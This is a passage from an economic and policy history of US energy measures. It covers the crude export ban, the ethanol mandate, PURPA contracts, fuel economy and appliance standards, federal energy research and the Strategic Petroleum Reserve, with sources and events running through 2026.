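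The oil industry published much larger numbers. *State Benefits From Lifting Oil Export Ban* (Green, 2015), written for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby, cited estimates by the consultancy ICF that lifting the ban could add up to 300,000 jobs and $38 billion of output in 2020, and save consumers $5.8 billion a year on fuel. But $38 billion was less than 0.2 percent of the American economy in 2020, and $5.8 billion is about $45 per household. The two sides' estimates of the cost are closer than the lobby made them appear. The ban mostly moved money from oil producers to refiners.

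Congress lifted the ban on crude oil exports in December 2015, in a spending law that also extended tax credits for wind and solar power. According to FedLaws' *The US Oil Export Ban* (2026), which credits EIA, crude exports have since grown from under half a million barrels a day to more than four million.

The ban therefore failed under either forecast. If American oil production had kept declining, there would have been little oil to export, with or without a ban. The best argument for the ban is that it would have kept oil at home during an embargo, but an emergency power is enough for that, and the president still has one. Resilience's *As U.S. oil and refined product exports soar* (2026) notes that the president would have to declare an emergency to impose a new ban, and suggests that Iran's closing of the Strait of Hormuz could count as one.

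The idea of limiting exports returned in 2026. In August, *‘All hands on deck’* (Lefebvre and Bikales, 2026) reported that oil executives and some White House officials were working to prevent any limit. In September, as fuel prices surged, President Trump was considering limits on diesel exports, according to *Trump floats diesel export ban despite past attacks on Biden energy policy* (Egan, 2026). A ban would cover diesel, which the 1975 law left out, so it could lower American diesel prices for a time. But refiners who can't sell diesel abroad have a reason to make less of it, and experts cited in *Trump’s proposed diesel exports ban could hurt Texas refineries* (Nogueras Ramos, 2026) expected shortages.

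### Ethanol

Fuel ethanol is an alcohol that American producers make almost entirely from corn. The 1978 exemption freed gasoline containing 10 percent ethanol from the federal fuel tax of 4 cents a gallon. Because ethanol made up a tenth of the blend, the exemption was worth 40 cents per gallon of ethanol. Hardly anyone was making fuel ethanol at the time. Producers made about 4 billion gallons in 2005. That year, Congress passed the first Renewable Fuel Standard, which required refiners and fuel importers to blend 7.5 billion gallons into the country's fuel by 2012. Producers made about 13 billion gallons in 2012.

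Breetz describes how the requirement then grew nearly fivefold in two years. In January 2007, with oil prices high and American oil production still falling, President George W. Bush proposed a target of 35 billion gallons of alternative fuel. Under a little-noticed escape clause in his plan, a company that found the fuel too expensive could pay a dollar a gallon instead. The target was deliberately high, and the clause would have made it work like a gasoline tax. Congress removed the clause and raised the target to 36 billion gallons by 2022.

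Of that, 16 billion gallons had to be cellulosic fuel, which comes from stalks, grass and wood instead of grain. Nobody was producing it commercially in 2007. Experts told Breetz the figure was impossibly high. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which sets the requirement for each year, has repeatedly had to cut it because companies could not make the fuel.

| Fuel | 2007 law's requirement for 2022 (billion gallons) | EPA's requirement for 2022 (billion gallons) |
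|---|---|---|
| Conventional, mostly corn ethanol | 15 | 15 |
| Cellulosic | 16 | 0.63 |
| Other advanced fuels, such as biodiesel | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 36 | 20.63 |

Cellulosic fuel accounts for the whole shortfall. Most of the small amount that companies supplied was gas from landfills and farm waste. By contrast, distillers already knew how to make corn ethanol, and production reached about 16 billion gallons in 2024. Selling more of it in the United States is difficult because most gasoline there already contains 10 percent ethanol. Forecasters in 2007 had expected gasoline use to keep growing, but it was about 135 billion gallons in 2022, so a 10 percent blend used only about 13.5 billion gallons of ethanol.

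The forecast of rising oil imports proved wrong within a few years, because shale output began to grow just after Congress passed the law. Supporters now rely more on ethanol's climate effect, which is disputed. Researchers at the federal Argonne National Laboratory estimated in 2021 that greenhouse gas emissions from corn ethanol are 44 to 52 percent lower than those from gasoline, per unit of energy. Tyler Lark and colleagues estimated in 2022 that they are no lower than gasoline's and probably at least 24 percent higher.

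The two estimates differ mainly over land. When distillers buy more corn, its price rises, and farmers plough grassland to grow more, which releases carbon from the soil. Lark's team compared the land farmers cultivated with what they would have cultivated without the mandate, and found 2.1 million extra hectares of cropland. Argonne used models that estimated a much smaller effect on land. It is hard to determine how much new cropland ethanol caused, but even Argonne's result implies a small benefit. A 10 percent blend gets about 7 percent of its energy from ethanol, so halving the emissions from that part cuts the total by 3 or 4 percent.

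Estimates suggest that ethanol raised crop prices much more than American food prices. Michael Roberts and Wolfram Schlenker estimated in 2013 that the mandate took about 5 percent of the world's calories from corn, wheat, rice and soybeans, and raised the prices of those crops by about 20 percent, after allowing for the leftover grain that livestock eat. The effect on American shoppers is small because most of what they pay for food covers processing, wages and transport. The Congressional Budget Office found that ethanol accounted for 10 to 15 percent of the roughly 5 percent rise in American food prices in the year to April 2008, or less than one percentage point. Families in poor countries who buy grain and cook it themselves bear more of the cost.

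Farm groups did not come up with the 36-billion-gallon target. According to Breetz, corn, ethanol and environmental groups all had concerns about so large an increase, but they bargained for provisions they liked and ended up supporting it. Farm groups have since become its main defenders. More than a third of the American corn crop now goes to ethanol plants, so repealing the mandate could lower the price of all corn, including corn sold for feed. Congress also protected distilleries by exempting existing plants and those under construction from its requirement that corn ethanol cut emissions by 20 percent compared with gasoline.

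Ethanol is useful regardless of whether the oil forecasts were right, because it raises gasoline's octane rating, which keeps engines from knocking. But refiners would probably keep blending much of what they use now if the mandate ended, so this benefit is a weak reason to require ethanol.

### How PURPA turned a fuel forecast into a contract

The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA) had two main parts for electricity. The part that drew attention at the time asked each state to consider charging customers prices closer to the real cost of power. Joskow says it led to little and people have largely forgotten it. The other part made utilities buy electricity from "qualifying facilities". These were cogeneration plants, such as a paper mill that makes electricity along with the steam it needs, and small plants that used renewable or waste fuel.

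A utility had to pay its "full avoided cost", which is what it would have spent to produce or buy the same power itself, so in principle its customers paid no more than they would have anyway. For power delivered immediately, the utility could calculate this cost from its current fuel bill. But plant developers needed loans, and banks wanted to know a plant's income for years ahead. In the early 1980s several states, including California, New York, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and all of New England, therefore required utilities to sign contracts for 20 to 30 years at high prices. Setting those prices in advance required a forecast of fuel costs over the same period.

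Here is an invented example. In 1983 a utility's marginal power station, the one it would run less if it bought power elsewhere, burns gas at $4 per million Btu. The station needs 10,000 Btu for each kilowatt-hour, so the utility's avoided cost is 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. Regulators expect gas prices to rise 6 percent a year and write the resulting power prices into the utility's 20-year contract with a 50-megawatt cogeneration plant. The plant runs 80 percent of the time and sells 350 million kilowatt-hours a year. Instead of rising, the gas price stays at $4 for three years, then falls to $2 and stays there.

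| Contract year | Gas price in the forecast | Contract price per kWh | Utility's actual avoided cost per kWh | Overpayment that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.00 | 4.0 cents | 4.0 cents | none |
| 4 | $4.76 | 4.8 cents | 2.0 cents | $9.7 million |
| 10 | $6.76 | 6.8 cents | 2.0 cents | $16.7 million |
| 20 | $12.10 | 12.1 cents | 2.0 cents | $35.4 million |

Over twenty years the utility pays $516 million for power it could have made for $161 million, and regulators generally let it recover the $354 million difference from its customers. The gap keeps widening because the contract price continues to compound long after the forecast has proved wrong. The plant's owner may also make a very large profit. In 2001, 62 percent of cogenerated electricity came from natural gas, according to Joskow's figures. In year 10, an owner burning gas would buy it at $2 and be paid a price based on gas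 at $6.76.

A fixed price can also help customers. If gas prices had risen by 8 percent a year, the same contract would have saved them $126 million. One such contract is a reasonable bet, but utilities signed many in the same few years, when fuel prices were near their peak and most forecasters expected them to rise, so the errors all went in the same direction. Regulators could have avoided most of the loss by paying a gas-fired plant a fixed amount for its construction cost and linking the rest of the price to actual gas prices. This approach is harder to apply to a wind farm, which buys no fuel and recovers nearly all its costs through the price.

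Hardly anyone in 1978 had planned the benefit that PURPA produced. Utilities had mostly built their own power stations, and the new contracts created a group of companies that built stations and sold the output. Joskow credits PURPA with stimulating cogeneration, which encouraged the development of efficient combined-cycle gas turbines and then interest in wider competition. The Fuel Use Act, another 1978 law, reinforced this effect. It discouraged utilities from building gas-fired stations but allowed exemptions for cogeneration plants, which received five of the 16 that the government granted in 1982.

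In 1992 Congress opened the wholesale market to independent producers more generally. President George H. W. Bush called this a "landmark provision" and said it would lower prices (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). Most of the gas-fired stations built around 2000 belong to this later period. In 2003 Joskow described the move to competitive electricity markets as difficult and unfinished, so its gains were still uncertain.

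How much of that to credit to PURPA is a matter of judgement, because gas decontrol and better turbines also mattered. PURPA did much less for renewable power, which supplied only about 2 percent of electricity in 2001, excluding hydroelectric dams. The law showed that independent plants could supply the grid, and it created an industry with an interest in a larger market. But this did not require twenty-year price forecasts. A state could have made utilities buy independent power at the current avoided cost, or asked producers to bid against each other, and the 1992 act widened competition without the old price schedules. States could therefore have had the benefits of competition while avoiding most of the losses.

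In 2005 Congress loosened the rules by letting regulators excuse utilities from buying power from qualifying plants that can sell in a competitive market. In 2020 federal regulators loosened them further by allowing states to make the energy price in new contracts vary with market conditions.

### Built plants, signed contracts and organised beneficiaries

The repeal of the Fuel Use Act in 1987 could not quickly reverse the previous decade's choices, because the coal stations were already built. A utility choosing between new stations compares their full cost, but once it has built one, only the running cost matters. Suppose a new coal station makes power at 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, of which 3.5 cents repays construction, and a new gas station makes it at 4.5 cents. Nobody would build the coal station, but if it already exists it can run for 2.5 cents, so the gas station can't displace it.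 The same holds for coal stations that utilities built because of high oil and gas prices, as they did most of them. Coal's share of American electricity was 44 percent in 1978 and 51 percent in 2001, and Clay and colleagues find that it remained above half until 2005.

Utilities that had signed contracts under PURPA remained bound by them when fuel prices fell, because Congress could change the rules for new contracts but not release buyers from existing ones. Some utilities paid to get out, including Niagara Mohawk in New York State, which in 1998 paid independent producers billions of dollars to end or rewrite their contracts. Customers at least knew when the overpayments would end, because the contracts had expiry dates, whereas a coal station can run for as long as its owner keeps repairing it.

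Organised beneficiaries can keep a measure in place without a plant or a contract, but only if they are stronger than the people who pay for it. The export ban let refiners buy cheap crude, and some of them lobbied to keep it. Oil producers were just as well organised and had more to gain from ending it, and the ban lasted only about three years after it began to hurt. Ethanol also has organised opponents, including oil refiners and livestock farmers who buy corn for feed. But corn growers are spread across many Midwestern states, each with two senators, and drivers and food buyers each lose too little to campaign against it.

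The form of a subsidy also affects how easily its supporters can defend it. By 2011 ethanol's tax break was a credit of 45 cents a gallon that cost the Treasury nearly $6 billion a year and needed periodic renewal. Congress let it lapse at the end of that year, when the mandate already required refiners to buy ethanol. The mandate costs the Treasury little and has no expiry date. The 2007 law set volumes only through 2022, but Congress had told the EPA to set later ones, so refiners must meet a yearly requirement unless Congress votes to end it.

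## 1975 to now: Efficiency standards and energy research

The Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975, which lowered the price of American crude oil, also required carmakers to sell more fuel-efficient cars. Each company's new cars had to average 18 miles per gallon (mpg) in model year 1978 and 27.5 in 1985, about twice the 1974 average for new American cars. The standards outlasted the price controls and the shortage, and in 1987 Congress passed similar rules for household appliances. Federal energy research also grew after the embargo and has lasted as long as the car standards.

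Fuel economy standards were milder than the tax Congress considered first. Knittel recounts that the tax would have been $1,000 on any car that got less than 13 mpg, and that the House rejected it by 235 votes to 166. The House then approved the standards by 306 to 86, and the carmakers did not fight them hard. They had already persuaded the government to postpone limits on exhaust pollution by arguing that the limits cost too much, and they could hope to do the same with fuel economy. In the mid-1980s, when oil was cheap again, they used that argument to persuade regulators to lower the car standard to 26 mpg.

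### How a fleet average works

The law averages the fuel that a company's cars burn, which gives a lower figure than averaging their mileage ratings. If a company sells n₁ cars of a model that does m₁ mpg, n₂ of a model that does m₂, and so on, its fleet average is

(n₁ + n₂ + …) ÷ (n₁/m₁ + n₂/m₂ + …).

Suppose a company sells 100,000 large cars that get 20 mpg and 100,000 small cars that get 40 mpg (invented figures). If every car drives one mile, the large cars burn 5,000 gallons and the small ones 2,500. The fleet therefore covers 200,000 miles on 7,500 gallons, or 26.7 mpg, which is below the 30 mpg average of the two ratings. The company misses a 27.5 mpg standard by 0.8 mpg. The original fine was $5 per car for each tenth of a mile per gallon, so the company owes $40 on each of its 200,000 cars, or $8 million.

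Selling another 20,000 small cars would bring the average to exactly 27.5. The company therefore has a reason to discount small cars and charge more for large ones, so the standard works like a tax on large cars that pays for a subsidy on small ones.

The company could also comply by selling about 17,000 fewer large cars. If those buyers choose its 18-mpg sport utility vehicle instead, its car fleet meets the standard but the country burns more fuel, because sport utility vehicles count as light trucks. Congress had let regulators set a separate, lower standard for light trucks, with farmers' and builders' pickups in mind. That standard was 20.7 mpg from 1996 to 2004. Light trucks were about a fifth of new vehicles in the mid-1970s and about half in the early 2000s. By federal estimates of real-world driving, the average for all new vehicles fell from 22.0 mpg in 1987 to 19.3 in 2004.

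The standards were not solely to blame, since gasoline was cheap and many families liked the roomier vehicles. But Congress also exempted light trucks from the small "gas guzzler" tax it passed in 1978, which applied to only 11 models in its first year. Since 2012, each vehicle's target has depended on the area between its wheels, which removed most of the reward for selling small cars and gave companies some reason to build bigger ones.

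### Did the standards or fuel prices save the fuel?

New cars used much less fuel by 1985, but gasoline had also become expensive. The table compares the car standard with the fuel economy of the cars companies sold and with the price of unleaded gasoline, not adjusted for inflation.

| Model year | Car standard (mpg) | Average of new cars (mpg) | Gasoline, per gallon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 18 | 19.9 | $0.67 |
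| 1980 | 20 | 24.3 | $1.25 |
| 1982 | 24 | 26.6 | $1.30 |
| 1985 | 27.5 | 27.6 | $1.20 |
| 1988 | 26 | 28.8 | $0.95 |
| 2000 | 27.5 | 28.5 | $1.51 |

In 1980 new cars beat the fuel economy standard by more than 4 mpg. Gasoline had nearly doubled in price in two years and buyers wanted small cars, so the standard had little effect. By 1988 gasoline was cheaper than in 1978 after inflation, yet new cars averaged nearly 9 mpg more than they had in 1978. Some of that gain came from better engineering that companies would have kept without the standard. But General Motors and Ford asked for a lower standard in the mid-1980s, which they probably would not have done if their customers had been demanding more efficient cars.

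The economist David Greene compared carmakers that had difficulty meeting the standards with those that met them easily, and concluded in 1990 that the standards had perhaps twice as much effect on fuel economy as fuel prices did. Other economists, such as Robert Crandall of Brookings, thought prices mattered more than Greene did. A National Research Council committee on the car standards estimated in 2002 that Americans would have been using about 2.8 million more barrels of oil a day if fuel economy had not improved since the 1970s. If Greene's ratio holds for the whole period, the standards accounted for about 1.9 million of those barrels, or almost a quarter of the 8 million barrels a day of net imports in 1979.

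Most of the 2002 committee thought that carmakers had met the standards partly by making cars smaller and lighter, and that this led to between 1,300 and 2,600 additional road deaths in 1993. Two members dissented.

American policy looks less successful in comparisons with other countries. Knittel found that fuel use per person on American roads grew more slowly after 1972 than in nearly all the other countries he studied, but American growth was in the middle once he adjusted for income and population density. He also points out that Americans had more room to cut because their cars used much more fuel per mile to begin with.

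### The case for a fuel tax

Most economists who have studied the question think a tax on gasoline would have saved the same amount of fuel at a lower cost. A standard affects only new cars, and replacing the cars already on the road takes about fifteen years. A standard also makes each mile cheaper to drive, so people drive a little more. A tax gives every driver a reason to save fuel immediately, whether by driving less, sharing a car, or buying a smaller one.

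Suppose a driver in 1975 covers 12,000 miles a year in a 15-mpg car, using 800 gallons of gasoline. A tax of 30 cents a gallon costs her $240 a year, but she may be no worse off if the government returns the money in equal payments to everyone. She still saves 30 cents in tax for each gallon she doesn't buy. A fuel economy standard doesn't affect her until she buys a new car.

Early in 1975 Congress's Joint Economic Committee recommended a gasoline tax of 30 cents a gallon, with about $25 billion a year going back to consumers. The federal tax was then 4 cents. Several of President Ford's senior advisers wanted something similar, but Ford refused, mainly because he thought it would hurt poorer and rural drivers. He called the idea "about as dead as any option I know". Polls showed that the public preferred price controls, rationing and taxes on inefficient cars. Since a gasoline tax lacked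 majority support, the practical alternative to efficiency standards was to do nothing about cars, and the standards look much better compared with that than with a gasoline tax.

For a few years, price controls strengthened the case for efficiency standards. Until 1981 Americans paid less than the world price for fuel, so they had too little reason to buy efficient cars. The Ford Foundation group that Hans Landsberg led in 1979 reasoned similarly. According to Joskow, it wanted to subsidize energy saving until the government allowed prices to reflect real costs.

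### Appliance standards after 1987

The 1975 act set only voluntary targets for appliances. In 1978 Congress told the Department of Energy to write binding standards, but the Reagan administration decided that most appliances needed none, and a federal court rejected that decision in 1985. By then California and other states had written their own rules. Manufacturers preferred one national rule to a different one in each state, so they negotiated a bill with environmental groups. Reagan vetoed it in 1986 and signed a nearly identical one in March 1987. The 1987 law bars the department from weakening a standard once it is final.

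In the early 1970s, a new refrigerator used about 1,800 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. In 2001, when the third set of federal limits took effect, a new refrigerator used about 500 and was larger. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the difference is $104 a year. Federal standards don't account for all of the decline, much of which happened before the first limits applied in 1990, under state rules and higher electricity prices.

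The argument for appliance standards does not depend on an energy shortage. Builders and landlords choose many of the refrigerators and water heaters that tenants and later owners pay to run. Even households that buy their own cannot easily tell how much an appliance will cost to run. Landsberg's group had concluded that governments could not mandate energy saving centrally, but this was too pessimistic for refrigerators.

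### The rollbacks of 2025 and 2026

The 1975 act still requires the government to set fuel economy standards for cars, but the government can set them low and enforce them weakly. In June 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the standards, announced in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Key Step* that the law forbids it to consider electric cars when deciding how high to set them. The following month Congress removed the fines for missing the standards. General Motors had paid $128.2 million in fines for 2016 and 2017, according to Claims Journal's *US Declares Biden Fuel Economy Rules Exceeded Legal Authority* (2025).

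In September 2026 NHTSA lowered the fuel economy target for 2031 from 50.4 mpg to 34.9, below the 39.1 it required in mid-2025. NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026) also loosens the standards for model years back to 2022 and changes how the government classifies vehicles. NPR's *The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars* (2026) reports that officials expect the rule to cut the price of a new car by about $1,300.

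The government also projects that buyers will spend over $1,600 more on fuel over a vehicle's life and that the country will burn 121 billion more gallons by 2050. *Trump Administration Sued Over Fuel Economy Rollback* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the groups suing to stop the rule, reports both figures. The extra fuel is about 5 billion gallons a year, or 4 percent of what Americans use now. Because buyers pay for the car at once and for fuel over many years, the savings on the car and the extra fuel spending nearly cancel. But the rule weakened the standards during the kind of oil shock that Congress wrote them for, when the war with Iran had pushed gasoline close to $4.50 a gallon. Buyers will probably lose money if the price stays there.

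New Jersey has also gone to court against the rule, according to *New Jersey joins court fight over federal fuel economy standards* (Knapp, 2026). A future government could tighten the standards again. Sue Helper, an economist quoted by NPR, worries that American companies will meanwhile lose practice in building the cars that foreign buyers want.

Appliance standards are harder to undo because of the 1987 provision against weakening them. In February 2026 the House voted 217 to 190 for a bill that would let the government repeal existing standards and would make new ones harder to adopt (Portuondo, 2026, *House approves bill gutting DOE authority over appliance efficiency*). The Senate would also have to pass it. In July the Department of Energy announced that it would "permanently end" appliance mandates, but it proposed something narrower, changes to the procedure it follows when it writes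 standards (Department of Energy, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates*). Its secretary, Chris Wright, complained about dryers that need several cycles to dry clothes.

The manufacturers told the department that they wanted a more predictable process, but that the changes should not apply to standards it had already finalised (Walton, 2026, *Stakeholders square off over proposed DOE appliance program changes*). This is probably because they have already paid to redesign their products, and repeal would help competitors who haven't.

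In June 2026 the Supreme Court set aside a ruling that had upheld the Biden administration's standards for furnaces and water heaters, and told the lower court to reconsider because the government planned to revise them (Law360, *High Court Reopens Review Of DOE Furnace Efficiency Rules*). In August an appeals court struck down the Biden-era standards for stoves and ovens because the Energy Department had bypassed public comment (KSL, *US appeals court voids Biden-era efficiency rule for stoves, ovens*). The older standards remain in force.

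### The 2001 audit of federal energy research

In the legislation that funded the Department of Energy's research for fiscal year 2000, Congress asked whether past research on energy efficiency and fossil fuels had been worth the money. The two programs had cost $22.3 billion since 1978, in 2000 dollars. In response, the National Research Council's *Energy Research at DOE* (2001) evaluated them through 39 case studies, counting realised and options benefits separately. Twenty-two of the studies covered most of the fossil fuel spending, but the other 17 covered only about a fifth of the efficiency spending, which the department had spread over many small projects.

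The committee sorted each project's benefits into a grid. The rows were economic, environmental and security benefits, and a benefit's column depended on whether the technology worked and whether anyone would have a reason to use it.

| Would economic conditions and policy favour using it? | Technology works | Still in development | Development failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Realised benefit | Knowledge benefit | Knowledge benefit |
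| Not now, but they might | Options benefit | Knowledge benefit | Knowledge benefit |
| No | Knowledge benefit | Knowledge benefit | Knowledge benefit |

The options column is the unusual one because it counts benefits that a technology would bring only if conditions changed. In an invented example, a process turns coal into gasoline at $70 a barrel, so it is not worth using while oil costs $25. If there is a one in ten chance that oil will cost $100 for a decade, and plants using the process would then make 100 million barrels a year, they would save $30 a barrel, or $30 billion over the decade. The process is therefore worth about $3 billion today, before any discount for the wait. Its value would be zero if only realised benefits were counted.

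The committee did not try to estimate such probabilities, so wishful thinking could have affected its valuations. It put a very high value on the option created by a government partnership with carmakers to design an 80-mpg family car, but no company sold that car. Nobody built a commercial coal-to-liquids plant in the United States either, even though oil passed $100 a barrel in 2008 and stayed near there from 2011 to 2014. Companies could not be sure the price would last, and shale was cheaper.

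The realised benefits rest on firmer ground. The table gives the committee's estimates in 1999 dollars.

| Program | Cost | Realised economic benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency, 1978–2000 | about $7 billion | about $30 billion |
| Fossil energy, 1978–1986 | $6.0 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Fossil energy, 1986–2000 | $4.5 billion | $7.4 billion |

The $30 billion came from the 17 efficiency cases alone, while the $7 billion was the cost of the entire program, so the benefits would have been about four times the cost even if every project outside the sample had produced nothing. The committee separately valued pollution reductions at $60 billion to $90 billion, mostly from one program that cut nitrogen oxides, which cause smog.

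Most of the $30 billion came from three fairly modest building projects, which improved refrigerators, the electronic ballasts that control the current in fluorescent lights, and windows with a thin coating that reflects heat back into the room. The committee thought it made sense that the government did well here, because private companies did little research. Construction is split among many small firms, and the person who pays for a better window is often not the one who saves on heating.

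The department did worst with large plants. Between 1978 and 1981, it spent over 73 percent of its fossil energy money on making liquids and gas from coal and oil shale. These projects were separate from the Synthetic Fuels Corporation but had the same fault. Officials skipped the middle stage of development and went straight from laboratory equipment to large demonstrations, which overran their budgets and produced little. The committee concluded that forcing uneconomic technologies into use "has not been a successful strategy".

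The audit's method probably makes the programs look somewhat better than they were. The committee assumed that the department had brought each technology to market five years sooner than private firms would have, and in most cases it found no reliable way to measure how much of the benefit was due to the government. It also added up costs and benefits from different years without discounting, though most of the costs came first. But it corrected the department's figures. For example, the department had overstated the gain from coated windows by ignoring the next best window on the market.

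Adding the gains from research to the gains from appliance standards would also count many of the same savings twice. The department's research often showed what a standard could reasonably require, and the standard then made every manufacturer adopt the result. The committee thought this combination explained much of the success.

### How much did federal research contribute to the shale boom?

The fossil cases included research on gas in the shale beds of the eastern United States. Geologists had long known that these rocks held gas, but the gas sits in tiny pores and barely flows to a well. The Eastern Gas Shales Project ran from 1976, when gas seemed to be running out, to 1992. Its researchers took rock samples from the Appalachian states, mapped natural cracks and tested ways of fracturing the rock. In 1986 they helped drill a horizontal well in West Virginia and fractured it in several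 stages. The project cost very roughly $100 million.

The committee put eastern shales in all three of its columns. Shale supplied about 2 percent of American gas in 2000 and nearly a quarter ten years later.

People disagree about how much credit the government deserves for shale gas. Writers at the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours public spending on technology, argued in 2012 that federal researchers had shown shale gas was worth pursuing and developed a way to track underground fractures by detecting tiny earthquakes. Public money also helped Mitchell Energy, the company that made shale profitable, pay for its first horizontal well in the Barnett Shale in Texas.

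Sceptics reply that the breakthrough came in Texas, where Mitchell had been working since 1981, mostly with its own money. In the late 1990s one of its engineers found that a cheap, watery fluid fractured the rock better than expensive gels. The method spread after 2000 because gas prices were high and American law lets landowners sell the gas beneath their land. Drillers had also received a federal tax credit for gas from unconventional sources since 1980. Zhongmin Wang and Alan Krupnick of Resources for the Future reviewed this history in 2013 and credited both public policy and private enterprise, without ranking them.

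The dispute hardly affects whether the research was worth its cost. The economists Catherine Hausman and Ryan Kellogg estimated in 2015 that cheaper gas from the boom was making the country about $48 billion a year better off, before counting environmental damage. With inflation and 5 percent interest, $100 million spent in the mid-1980s was equivalent to somewhat under $1 billion in 2013. The project therefore paid for itself if it brought the boom forward by about a week.

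That calculation counts only a project already known to have succeeded, so a fairer test is whether the gains also cover the failures. By the committee's count, the benefits of the 1978–86 fossil program fell $2.6 billion short of its costs, or about $16 billion by 2013 on the same terms. If federal research sped up the boom by at least four months, it also made up for the failed coal plants.

### The four questions

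The standards and the better research projects produced benefits greater than their costs, even though the depletion forecasts were wrong. The evidence for this is strong for refrigerators and building research. Car standards saved less money once fuel became cheap, and the deaths from lighter cars count against them, but they saved a large amount of fuel.

If oil had run short, each gallon saved would have been worth more, but the standards would have mattered less, because people would have bought small cars anyway when fuel was expensive, as they did in 1980. Car standards change behaviour most when fuel is cheap, unlike synthetic fuel plants, which are useful only when it is expensive.

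Their second justifications, lower bills and cleaner air, were strong enough to win votes without a shortage. Congress passed the appliance law in 1987, a year after the oil price collapsed. The record for cars is more mixed. From 1995 to 2000, when oil was cheap, Congress barred regulators from even preparing higher standards. Standards rose again after 2010, mainly because of climate change. But a second justification protects a measure only while the government accepts it. In February 2026 EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) withdrew the legal basis for limiting greenhouse gases from vehicles, and by September the fuel economy standards had fallen too.

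The government can undo these measures easily. It can rewrite a car standard in about a year, though carmakers may already have spent money on meeting the old one. Stopping a research project is even easier, and its results remain available. Officials closed the Eastern Gas Shales Project in 1992, when gas was cheap, and drillers could still use its maps and rock samples when the price rose ten years later.

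## 1974 to now: Emergency oil stocks and their use in the 2026 shortage

The 1975 act that set fuel economy standards and restricted crude exports also authorised the government to store up to a billion barrels of crude oil, with a first goal of 500 million. Congress wanted this stockpile, the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, in case foreign suppliers cut off oil again as they had in 1973. That could happen even if the world had plenty of oil in the ground, so the case for the reserve did not depend on the depletion forecasts being right. Governments have since drawn on it in several emergencies, most heavily relative to its size in 2026, during the war with Iran.

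### Why a stockpile suits interruptions

An oil stockpile can cover a temporary loss of supply, but it can only delay the effects of a permanent one. Suppose an embargo cuts American supply by 2 million barrels a day. A reserve of 500 million barrels could replace the missing oil for about eight months, by which time the embargo may have ended or other suppliers may have stepped in. If domestic output instead fell by 2 million barrels a day and never recovered, the reserve would still run out after about eight months, and the shortfall would remain.

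People could therefore support the reserve whatever their views on depletion. Joskow notes that the two 1979 studies that rejected the idea that the world was running out of energy both favoured a stockpile. The Ford Foundation's group thought sudden cuts in supply were certain.

The forecasts influenced how large a reserve the U.S. government wanted. The original goal of 500 million barrels was roughly what the country imported in its three highest consecutive months. In April 1977, when officials expected imports to keep climbing, President Carter's energy plan doubled the goal to a billion barrels. The reserve peaked at nearly 727 million barrels in 2010, and since 2020 the United States has exported more petroleum than it has imported.

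### What the reserve holds and who can release it

GAO's *Energy Security* (2026) describes 60 caverns at four sites on the coasts of Texas and Louisiana, thousands of feet underground. Engineers made them by pumping water into natural salt domes. To get the oil out, operators pump more water in at the bottom, and the lighter oil rises through a well to a pipeline. To refill a cavern, they pump in new oil to push out the salty water, then dispose of that water underground or at sea. Fresh water dissolves some of the cavern wall each time, so a cavern can be emptied only a limited number of times, about five for those the government built. Engineers designed the system to deliver 4.4 million barrels a day, starting within 13 days of an order, and to refill at about a sixth of that speed.

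The president can order a sale after finding that a "severe energy supply interruption", or the country's obligations under an international agreement, requires it. The act defines such an interruption as a shortage of significant scope and duration that may do major harm to national safety or the economy. The shortage must result from a cut in imports or domestic supply, sabotage or a natural disaster. A steep price rise can also qualify, but only if an emergency caused it by significantly reducing supply. The act doesn't specify a price or a number of missing barrels, which leaves the president a great deal of discretion. The energy secretary can also lend oil to companies, which return it later with some extra, and Congress can order sales by law, both without such a finding.

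Oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974. Each of its 32 members must hold oil stocks equal to 90 days of its net imports in the previous year, in government or company tanks. The United States is now a net exporter, so it has no stockholding requirement, though GAO notes that its partners would still ask it to contribute to a joint release.

Members release oil together because oil has a world price. When one country sells from its stocks, the price falls for every importer, so each is tempted to leave the selling to others. Agreed shares reduce that temptation. The American share is just over 40 percent.

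### Releases from 1991 to 2025

The reserve was of little use in the second oil shock because it held only 91 million barrels at the end of 1979. The government bought most of the rest in the early 1980s, when oil prices were near their peak.

The first emergency sale came late too. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the price of oil rose from about $21 a barrel to about $40 by October. President George H. W. Bush waited until 16 January 1991, when the air war began, to order a release. The next day the price fell by about a third, probably more because traders saw that Saudi oil fields were safe than because of the release. The government offered nearly 34 million barrels and sold 17.3 million.

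The table lists the five releases that the United States has made jointly with other IEA members.

| Year | Cause | American release (million barrels) | Share of the reserve at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Gulf War | 17.3 | 3% |
| 2005 | Hurricane Katrina | 11.0 | 2% |
| 2011 | War in Libya | 30.6 | 4% |
| 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 180.0 | 31% |
| 2026 | War with Iran | 172 planned | 41% |

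The department also lent oil more than a dozen times after hurricanes and other local emergencies. In 2020, the reserve, which was meant for shortages, helped during a glut. The pandemic had cut demand and companies were running out of places to put their oil, so the department stored 32 million barrels for them and returned 29.5 million the next year.

Between fiscal years 2017 and 2023, Congress ordered non-emergency sales of about 141 million barrels from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, and 119 million of those paid for unrelated federal spending. After the 2022 release it cancelled 140 million barrels of further sales and took back $10.4 billion that the 2022 sales had earned. That was a fair trade, since it kept the oil in the reserve for about $74 a barrel. But the National Taxpayers Union, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, has a point that Congress treated the reserve as a "legislative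 ATM".

### Is the reserve worth its cost?

Holding 400 million barrels at $70 ties up $28 billion. If the government borrows at 4 percent, that costs $1.1 billion a year before any spending on pumps or staff. Whether this is too much depends on how much damage oil shocks do, and economists disagree about that. Joskow wrote in 2003 that empirical studies did not support the belief that the damage is enormous. Bohi and Darmstadter, writing in Resources in 1994, called the reserve a sort of backstop for calming the world price in a crisis, but thought the question of its proper size was still unsettled.

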